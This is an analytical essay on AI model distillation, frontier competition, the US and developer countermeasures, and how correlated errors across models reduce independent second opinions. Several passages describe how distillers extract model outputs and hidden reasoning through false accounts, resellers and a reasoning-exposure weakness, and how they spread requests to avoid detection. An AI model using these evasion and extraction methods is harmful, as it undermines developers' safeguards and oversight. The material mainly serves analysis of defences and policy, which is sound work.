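Developers are still entering below the frontier. Two days after Meta published its weights, Lambert noted that the American company Reflection had announced its first model and that the French developer Mistral had announced a new one. So far, the evidence fits the prediction that distillation increases the number of developers below the frontier better than the prediction that it reduces the number at the frontier.

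A developer's other businesses may matter as much as its rank. Martens notes that Microsoft can sell AI with its office software, and Meta with its advertising. Common Wealth's *Heads I Win, Tails I Win* (2025) argues that American cloud companies benefit from cheap Chinese models. Google, for example, can lose a Gemini customer to an open-weight model and still rent that customer the chips to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, so slipping to third or fourth place would hurt them more than it would hurt Google.

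### Tasks where a small lead keeps its value

The value of a lead also depends on whether users can correct a model's mistakes. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), an unsigned theoretical paper, classifies tasks by length and tolerance for errors. Writing software is a long task that tolerates errors, because a program can run tests and try again. Driving, which can be a short task, tolerates few errors, as do drug discovery and running critical infrastructure, which are long tasks.

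If a model gets each step right with probability p and can retry a failed step r times, it completes a task of n steps with probability

[1 − (1 − p)^(1 + r)]ⁿ.

Suppose the leader's model gets 99.9% of steps right and the follower's gets 99%. The task has 100 steps and is worth $1,000 if all of them are right.

| Can the model correct mistakes? | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Value of the leader's advantage |
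|---|---|---|---|
| No | 90.5% | 36.6% | $539 |
| One retry at each step | 99.99% | 99.0% | $10 |

If the follower's model costs $50 less for the whole task, a customer should choose the leader's model in the first case and the follower's in the second. This calculation assumes the model detects every mistake and retries cost nothing.

*The Power Game* adds that customers can give a more reliable model longer tasks. Under the paper's assumptions, halving the error rate doubles the best task length. If a task's value rises with its length to the power 1.5, the more reliable model is worth about 2.8 times as much to customers, even if both models do equally well on everyday questions.

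The theory predicts that followers will catch up first in coding, which is where Kimi K3 did well. It predicts revenue less well. In November 2026, OpenRouter users still spent more than twice as much on Claude Opus 5.5 for coding as on Kimi K3.1 Pro. One explanation is that mistakes in professional coding can be serious and hard to detect. Tests will catch a program that crashes, but they may miss a security flaw that somebody exploits a year later.

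Frontier developers therefore have a reason to concentrate on long tasks that tolerate few errors, since copying reduces their income least there. A capability monopoly would also be hardest to erode in these tasks. But they give a developer less training data, because mistakes are often hidden or too serious to allow. *The Task Frontier Race* finds that a lead grows through use only if the leader learns from its customers faster than rivals ordinarily catch up. If distillation doubles the rate at which rivals catch up, the leader needs a market twice as large for its lead to grow this way.

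### Whether followers still do original research

Copying may weaken followers' incentives more than leaders'. In the table based on Aghion's model, raising h from 0 to 1 cuts a level company's research by about 60% and a follower's by 86%. A follower that will soon catch up anyway has little reason to fund its own research.

The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work. Martens raises the same worry about the whole network of models learning from one another. If most developers copy, fewer produce anything new to copy, and the quality of every model's answers may eventually suffer.

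A follower can make money without advancing the best available technology. *The Task Frontier Race* describes a developer whose improved model is still worse than the leader's at everything. The improvement makes no new task possible, but it can win customers from the leader. The work can still be worthwhile, because those customers may get a lower price and the world gets a second supplier.

DeepSeek is the clearest evidence that followers still innovate. Martens cites Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek cut training costs eightfold but its model was only half as good as the best, for a net gain of about four times. Martens attributes much of this to the shortage of advanced chips, which forced DeepSeek to use the ones it had more efficiently. Distillation did not remove that pressure, and it may even have freed money and computing power for research. Aghion's model leaves out this last effect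 because its companies can always afford the research they want.

Followers' best-known inventions have mostly made training and running models cheaper, which is a sensible focus for companies that can copy some abilities but not chips. As a result, followers might not be ready to take over the search for new abilities if leaders cut back.

### Why rising investment does not settle the question

Investment in frontier models has kept rising while distillation has spread. OpenAI could hardly have raised as much money as it did in 2026 if copying had destroyed the incentive to build such models. The strongest version of the free-riding argument, that copying destroys this incentive, has therefore been wrong so far.

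Copying could still keep investment lower than it would otherwise be, even if investment rises because the market has grown so quickly. Suppose a leader earns $2 billion a month and expects to stay ahead for 12 months. It can afford to spend up to $24 billion on a model. A few years later, it earns $8 billion a month, but copying has cut its expected lead to four months. It can now afford $32 billion, which is a third more than before but far less than the $96 billion it could have afforded with a 12-month lead.

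Investors may also be looking beyond the profits of the next few months. Sevilla and colleagues point out that investors often accept early losses in exchange for growth, and that one developer might later pull ahead through a secret method or more computing power. If investors are betting on that, a series of short leads won't discourage them as long as they still expect a developer to gain a lasting one.

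The timing of spending plans is also weak evidence. Martens writes that large technology companies "doubled down" after DeepSeek's success, citing Meta's plan to spend $65 billion in 2025 and Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion. But Meta announced its plan two days after the date Martens gives for R1's release, too soon for a considered response, and Microsoft was repeating an existing plan.

How developers divide spending between kinds of research would be better evidence of copying's effect than how much they spend in total. If copying discourages investment, developers would move money from abilities that followers reproduce quickly to those that are hard to copy. If the wish to escape competition is stronger, they would spend most where followers are closest. Frontier developers still invest heavily in coding, where followers are very close, which favours the second possibility. But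 coding is also the most lucrative area and helps developers build their next models, so they might have invested heavily in it even if nobody had copied them.

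## Restrictions on distillation and on access to the best models

Frontier developers can also protect their investment by making their models harder to copy or by keeping the best ones to themselves. The American government began to help them in 2026, and by November some followers had slowed down. But most of these measures also affect companies and researchers who haven't opened fraudulent accounts.

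### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using the companies' model outputs to build competing models. A developer that breaks this rule can lose its account and be sued for breach of contract. Neither penalty does much to deter a company in China that signed up under a false name.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains why other American laws add little protection against distillation. Copyright protects works by human authors, which leaves out most of what a model writes. Patents protect particular methods, but a distiller can learn from a model's answers without using its developer's methods. Trade-secret law protects information a company keeps hidden, but anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers.

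Sokhansanj accepts that hidden reasoning would be a different matter, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a later notice to customers, describes a weakness that could let users see Claude's hidden reasoning, and a common distillation technique that exploited the weakness. A trade-secret claim therefore looks somewhat stronger than it did in July.

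The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may be more useful. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a service's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act, but opening false accounts after a developer has cut off access might be. Developers therefore have better legal grounds for acting against deception than against distillation itself.

Contract terms have not stopped American competitors either. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

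### Detecting distillers and hiding the reasoning

To enforce its terms, a developer has to recognise distillers among its ordinary customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists four kinds of clue: what customers ask, who they claim to be, where their requests come from and how they behave over time. Resellers can disguise all of these except the questions. A distiller can also spread its requests across a developer, several cloud companies and a marketplace such as OpenRouter, so that nobody sees the whole campaign. Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts with the companies whose models they use.

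According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report by 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. CNAS found a reseller that lists the cost of bans among its normal operating expenses.

Developers also try to make their models' outputs less useful to distillers, mainly by hiding the models' reasoning. Anthropic tested how much this helps by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The degree of protection depends on the students' scores before training. Summaries would have provided 58% of the gain from full reasoning if the students started at 60%, but only 17% if they started at 70%.

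In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic restricted how customers can reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning and introduced software that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that these measures cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%.

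Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut, the low end of that range, would have left 10 billion, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. A 99% cut, the high end, would have left 1 billion, a quarter of what DeepSeek used.

Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business, which came to trillions of tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the July price of Claude Mythos 5's output, each trillion would bring in $50 million, about 0.3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The distillers mostly used cheaper models, so Anthropic could probably afford the loss. A smaller developer might find it harder to turn away paying customers.

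A developer could also alter its model's answers so that students learn less from them. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a contest in which the teacher's owner tries to minimise what a student learns while keeping the answers useful to customers, and the student's developer concentrates on the answers that teach the most. Clear, complete answers are useful to both customers and distillers, so making them less useful to distillers also makes them somewhat less useful to customers. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

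One company's defences may also just send distillers elsewhere, as Anthropic warned when it urged other developers to adopt similar defences. Six weeks later, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive substitutes. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which is harder to stop than direct requests, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

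### Warnings shared among competitors

Because a distiller can move from one developer to the next, the leading developers have begun to warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to work on safety. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that the three leading developers were using the forum to share information about distillation.

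CNAS would like the forum to add xAI, which was not a member in June, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter. Members could compare coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts without revealing the prompts. CNAS also wants the American authorities to confirm that sharing these warnings is legal, because competition law makes companies cautious about cooperating with rivals.

Exchanging warnings about false accounts is far from agreeing to withhold an ability, so it does not mean the leading developers are acting as a single group. But their terms forbid using their models to build any competing model. If they shared the names of everyone who broke those terms, a start-up that broke one leader's terms could lose access to every leader's models. Limiting the sharing to cases that meet CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation would avoid this, because the definition covers only large-scale, unauthorised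 extraction for the benefit of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

### Keeping the best models back

The surest way to prevent distillation is not to sell a model to the public. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to a few chosen organisations, citing the risk of cyberattacks. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on LessWrong, this let Anthropic watch how people used the model and gave its partners time to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them.

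The public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for 15 weeks. Claude Fable 5's safeguards restrict some requests that involve cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or that look like distillation.

For those nine weeks, Anthropic was partly in the position of a capability monopolist. It chose which organisations could use the model to repair their software first. It probably chose carefully, but nobody outside the company had a say unless Anthropic gave them one. The arrangement was temporary, though, and rivals were working on similar abilities.

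A developer that keeps a model for internal use gives up sales, which limits how long it can afford to do so. That limit is weaker if the model speeds up the developer's own research. Keeping the model internal also prevents other developers from distilling it, so this restriction is the most likely to lead to a lasting capability monopoly.

### Access at the government's discretion

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. President Trump's executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and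 disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different owners and suppliers, yet one government restricted access to the best models of both within weeks. A customer in Europe or India who used both in case one became unavailable would have had less protection than expected. Open-weight models do not carry this risk once people have downloaded them, which helps explain their appeal outside the United States.

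### Washington's measures against distillation

The federal campaign against distillation began on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Kratsios promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. He also called legitimate distillation a vital part of making open models. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

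Members of Congress have proposed several laws. None of those in the table had taken effect when the sources cited here described them.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Create a public list of foreign distillers and authorise sanctions against them | A House committee passed it unanimously in April |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control the use of American chips over the internet | CNAS was urging Congress to pass it in June |
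| China FIREWALL Act | Ban federal agencies from using Chinese models, or software built on them | Two House members introduced it in October |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have the government's standards institute define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance | Two House members announced it in October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Ban the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and others substantially derived from them | Part of a draft bill in October |

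The first of these has attracted the most criticism. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises objections that the bill relies too much on breaches of companies' terms of service. Because a company can rewrite its terms at any time, it could change who is liable to federal sanctions. Critics want the law to apply only where there is both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to make the government publish evidence for each accusation, and to protect open-source work and safety research. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling on Congress to pass the bill.

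The September advisory, in which American security agencies named six Chinese developers, did not immediately lead to sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation. Listing them might not have cut off their access to models anyway because, as CNAS explains, the Commerce Department does not treat answers from an API as goods subject to export controls.

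The department does control chips, and a rule that took effect on 19 November extends that control to computing in other countries. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The American start-up Poolside had wanted 40,000 chips for one cluster. Below the limit, a Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power to serve some customers or run small experiments, but probably not enough to train a frontier model.

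### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November, Reuters published the first detailed evidence that these measures were slowing Chinese developers. The story, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It now hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

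Longer intervals between releases would widen the capability gap even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3 was about five months behind the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Moonshot released it. If Moonshot released a model that close to the frontier every six months, it would be 11 months behind just before each release and eight months behind on average. With a year between releases, those figures would rise to 17 and 11 months.

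The two restrictions probably explain different parts of the delays. GLM-5.5 was due in November, and the chip rule took effect only on the 19th, too late to be a likely reason that such a large model was not nearly ready. One source blamed distillation safeguards for part of that delay. The chip rule accounts only for the possible further delay into 2027. A source said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work but did not say by how much. The forecast of a year between releases concerns only chips and assumes a complete loss of access to them abroad, which had not happened.

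Distillation lets a follower do more with its computing power, so the two restrictions also affect each other. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's computing power, and distillation multiplies the follower's effective computing power by five. New chip limits then halve the follower's computing power, and safeguards reduce the gain from distillation from fivefold to twofold. The delays below assume, as before, that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months.

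| Restrictions | Effective gap in computing power | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 5 = 2 | 8 months |
| Chip limits only | 20 / 5 = 4 | 16 months |
| Safeguards only | 10 / 2 = 5 | 19 months |
| Both | 20 / 2 = 10 | 27 months |

In this example, chip limits add about 8 months and safeguards add about 11, regardless of which is applied first. The real combined effect could be larger, because a follower that loses access to its teacher model needs more chips for its own reinforcement learning.

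Comparing Moonshot and Z.ai over the next year should help to separate the effects of the November rule from those of safeguards. Moonshot rents computing power abroad for training and has been looking for more in Europe. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The November rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more, while safeguards should hurt both. If Z.ai keeps falling behind despite having its own chips, safeguards would be a likely cause, though Chinese chips may also cause delays.

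Chinese developers are also adapting. Three days before the Reuters story, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and a new design that the company says lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the restrictions will have pushed Z.ai towards a more efficient design, as the chip shortage did with DeepSeek.

### Who else the restrictions shut out

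The leaders' terms of service apply to American start-ups and universities as well as to Moonshot, and the start-ups and universities are more likely to obey them. The leaders can still distil their own models, as Anthropic acknowledged in February when it accused Chinese rivals of distilling its models. Restrictions therefore reduce what followers gain from distillation but not what the leaders gain, which widens the effective gap between the leaders and all followers.

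Restrictions on distillation may hurt newcomers the most. Interconnects argues that distillation helps unevenly and can greatly improve a skill for which a developer has not yet built its own training methods. Established laboratories have such methods for most skills, but start-ups have few of them. The article adds that most distillation is harmless work such as cleaning up existing data.

Academic researchers have long trained models on the leaders' outputs too. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, learned from GPT models or conversations with them. Researchers who want to stay within the rules now need an open-weight teacher, and many of the best are Chinese. If section 1651 became law, the Defense Department might have to avoid models trained with Chinese teachers. The ban could apply to Inkling, which learned from Kimi K2.5's answers, and to Cursor's Composer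 2, which started from K2.5's weights. Cursor says only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the original Kimi model, so much would depend on what "substantially derived" means.

Anthropic briefly went much further than restricting distillation. When it released Fable 5 in June, it made the model less helpful with work on frontier language models, such as building systems for pretraining or designing AI chips. Customers could not see when this was happening. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that building competing models with Claude already broke its terms. A day later, Willison (2026) quoted an apology from Anthropic that called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". In it, Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but did not say that customers should be free to build competitors with Claude.

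The restrictions also burden ordinary customers. On several models, the new limits on reusing Claude's reasoning apply only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so new companies face stricter rules than established ones. On Anthropic's newest models, the limits apply to everyone, and some businesses have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic says that its detection software wrongly flags fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. At that rate, up to a million of every billion legitimate requests could be wrongly blocked. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September.

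### The arguments for and against restrictions

Anthropic's main argument is that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities, so people could use the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CNAS adds that China's army and security services already use models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers.

Sokhansanj replies that nobody knows how much distillation adds to these dangers. DeepSeek makes some of China's best models, yet in February Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to it than to Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic's September figures weaken this example, since they show more than 12 million exchanges with DeepSeek in two weeks. But the general point still holds, and even CNAS says that measuring the effect directly would require training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Before Congress adopts strong measures, Sokhansanj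 wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to find out whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. CNAS argues that policymakers can't wait for complete information.

Anthropic's argument also treats acquiring a dangerous ability and releasing it carelessly as one problem. Distillation may explain how a follower acquired the ability, but the follower decides whether to add safeguards and publish the weights. A company that developed the same ability alone could release it just as carelessly. Restricting distillation would help by delaying when followers get the ability, but it would not make the eventual release safer.

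Some politicians value the delay itself. Representative George Whitesides told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that every month gained is a month to build safeguards. That may be true if the leading developers use the time well, but each month also prolongs their monopoly on the capability.

OpenAI's case is mostly about free-riding, and its critics usually answer that copying has not stopped investment so far. Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsored the AI Cyber Defense Act with Whitesides, has a more specific fear that China could follow 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake the United States once American investors run out of money. To overtake it, Chinese companies would suddenly need enormous numbers of chips and researchers used to working without a leader to learn from. Export controls make the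 chips hard to get, and years of copying would be poor preparation for the research.

Among the opponents, American companies have mostly defended distillation as a technique. More than 200 organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that Microsoft hosts. They ask lawmakers not to confuse a widely used technique with theft, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted rules. CNAS and the White House say they already make this distinction. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI and Google signed although they have accused others of distilling their models.

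Both camps would punish companies that use false accounts to get around a ban, so they are closer than their language suggests. They disagree mainly about honest customers who break a developer's terms by building a competitor. Sokhansanj opposes giving developers anything like ownership of their models' answers, partly because they built those models from other people's writing and research. He thinks AI would become more concentrated if developers could learn from everyone else's work but stop others from learning from their models. The open letter does not settle this question, since the "commercial frameworks" it recommends could include terms that forbid competing models.

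Chinese critics accuse the United States of a double standard. The Fudan University article points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and that Cursor built Composer 2 on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, without saying so at first. The settlement is awkward for Anthropic, though one company's wrongdoing does not excuse another's. The comparison with Cursor is weaker, because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on. The article is more persuasive when it argues that restrictions protect leading developers' profits. A law that enforced those developers' bans on competing models would protect their profits directly, though laws against fraud would do so only incidentally.

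### When forcing openness backfires

Governments worried about the power of leading developers could instead require them to share more. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how this might leave customers worse off, which they call the openness trap.

Their model covers two periods. In the first, an established developer chooses a price and how much useful information to publish about its AI model, possibly including the weights. A business then adapts the AI model for its own product, and that experience makes it cheaper to keep using the same one later. In the second period, a rival offers a competing AI model. The information the established developer published makes the rival's model easier to adopt too. The established developer's best strategy depends on how much the business learns from experience.

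| Learning from experience | Price | Openness | What the business does in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ("Harvest") | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Moderate ("Defend") | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Strong ("Dominate") | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

When learning is strong, the developer charges little in the first period because it expects to keep the customer and earn more later. If the government requires full openness, the rival's model becomes so easy to adopt that the developer can no longer keep the customer. The developer therefore raises its first-period price to take what profit it can in that period.

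Suppose the low-price strategy is worth 100 to society in each of two periods. Under a full-openness rule, the higher price reduces the first period's value to 70, while easier switching raises the second period's to 120. The total falls from 200 to 190, so the rule leaves society worse off. If easier switching instead raised the second period's value to 140, the total would be 210 and the rule would help.

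The trap can disappear if businesses can apply what they have learned from using one developer's model to another's. Many of OpenRouter's customers, who switch models easily, are probably in this position. A bank that has spent a year building and testing its systems around Claude is closer to the case Xu and colleagues worry about. Xu and colleagues also assume that there is only one established developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, so a developer that raised its price might lose customers at once.

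## Whether models trained on each other's outputs remain distinct

Being able to switch developers protects customers from high prices even if every developer's model gives the same answers, but it does not protect them from a mistake that all the models make. If ten developers trained their models on the outputs of the same teacher model, they could still compete on price, but a customer who consulted all ten models could get far fewer than ten independent answers.

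### What shared errors do to a second opinion

Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of questions. Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, so that 5% of questions defeat all three. On the other 95%, each model errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The share of questions on which all three fail is then

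0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%,

which is fifty times as many as before. Adding models does not help much, as the results of a majority vote show.

| Models voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Proposals for combining many models often assume that the models are independent. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some models judge others' abilities and then send each question to the most suitable one. It appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if independent judges are each right more often than not, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. In the last column of the table, the error rate stays at or above 5% however many voters there are.

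### How a better system can lower welfare

A shared system can do harm even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

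Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its next choice. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the other firm uses a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

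For example, suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are unsuitable. A firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the excellent candidate is equally likely to come second or last, and the other two are in random order. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

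| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm uses, so both adopt it. The chance that one of them hires the excellent candidate then falls to 85%, from 88% when both used their own evaluators. If the algorithm misses that candidate, a second firm following the same ranking finds them only half the time, while a fresh evaluation would find them 70% of the time.

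The result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better. If it ranked the excellent candidate first 80% of the time, sharing it would raise the combined chance to 90%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much welfare a similar hiring market can lose and finds no grave risk there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also requires firms to compete for the same people. It therefore doesn't apply to two hospitals that check drug doses with similar models, though both can still give the wrong dose.

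### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar real models' errors are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

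When two models both answered a question on Helm incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the average was 42% against 13%. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

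Two models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if different companies had made them. A customer who consults the two best models may therefore get less independent advice than one who consults two mediocre ones, though the best models also make fewer mistakes.

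Random guessing is a low standard, however. People who write exams often include a wrong answer that reflects a common misunderstanding, so two students who both miss a question would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Better models may agree more often only because the questions they still get wrong are the most misleading ones. The study shows that models' errors overlap, but it can't show how much of the overlap comes from how companies build the models.

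Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But some applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 competent recruiters would also have rejected them.

### Whether models have the same ideas

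In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 models on requests with no right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity between two lists is near 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and near 0 if they are unrelated.

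Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared some phrases word for word. Jiang and colleagues could not tell why, but suggested that developers might use similar data sources or train on text that other models had written.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to the original study's baseline. That study had compared its similarity scores with the score for answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Against this higher baseline, the least similar pairs of models were hardly alike, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were still similar.

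Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that models favour certain ideas. In their test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the answers they had paid people to write.

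### Separating distillation from other causes

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation. They had a model compare other models' answers with GPT-4o's and rate the similarity from 1 to 5.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |
| Doubao Pro | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
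| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| An earlier GPT-4o | 4.24 |

Two Chinese models were almost as close to GPT-4o as its earlier version was, but a third, ByteDance's Doubao, was among the least similar. To check the measure, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the data from their evaluation. The model's score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one round of training to 4.22 after three. Distillation can therefore produce high scores, though testing a model on the questions it was trained on exaggerates the effect. The check also does not rule out other causes.

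Web text is one such cause, because it now contains much writing by ChatGPT and other models. Lee and colleagues also pressed models to contradict the facts about who had made them. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B wrongly identified itself as another known model in 29% of these tests, and the assistant-tuned version did so in 8%. Lee and colleagues read the higher figure as a sign of more distillation, but the base model may have picked up the names from its pretraining text. The tuned version gave the answers least like GPT-4o's, which suggests that misidentifying itself and answering like another model have different causes.

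Architecture also affects how similar models are. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture. Developers also train for the same benchmarks and hire one another's researchers, who bring their methods with them. These influences are harder to measure, since you can't tell from a model's answers who designed its training.

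Checking whether a model resembles one teacher in particular can help separate the effect of distillation from that of shared web text, benchmarks and methods. Those shared influences should make a trailing developer's model more like all the leading models, while training on Claude's outputs should make it more like Claude than like GPT.

### Tracing a model's lineage

Researchers have made more progress in detecting whether one model began from another's weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers. In a test of 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

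That is good enough to check a specific suspicion but not to search for copies at random. If one pair in a hundred is related, a search of 10,000 pairs would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag 99. The method also relies on inherited weights, which a student lacks if its developer pretrained it separately and used only the teacher's text.

*TokenPrint* (2026) compares models that share no weights, but its results are meant as leads for further investigation. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that one earlier method based on models' answers can link two models without showing which came first, so it may not reveal which one copied the other. Another method can determine the order, but it needs both models' weights, so it does not work on closed models such as Claude.

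### When Kimi K3 called itself Claude

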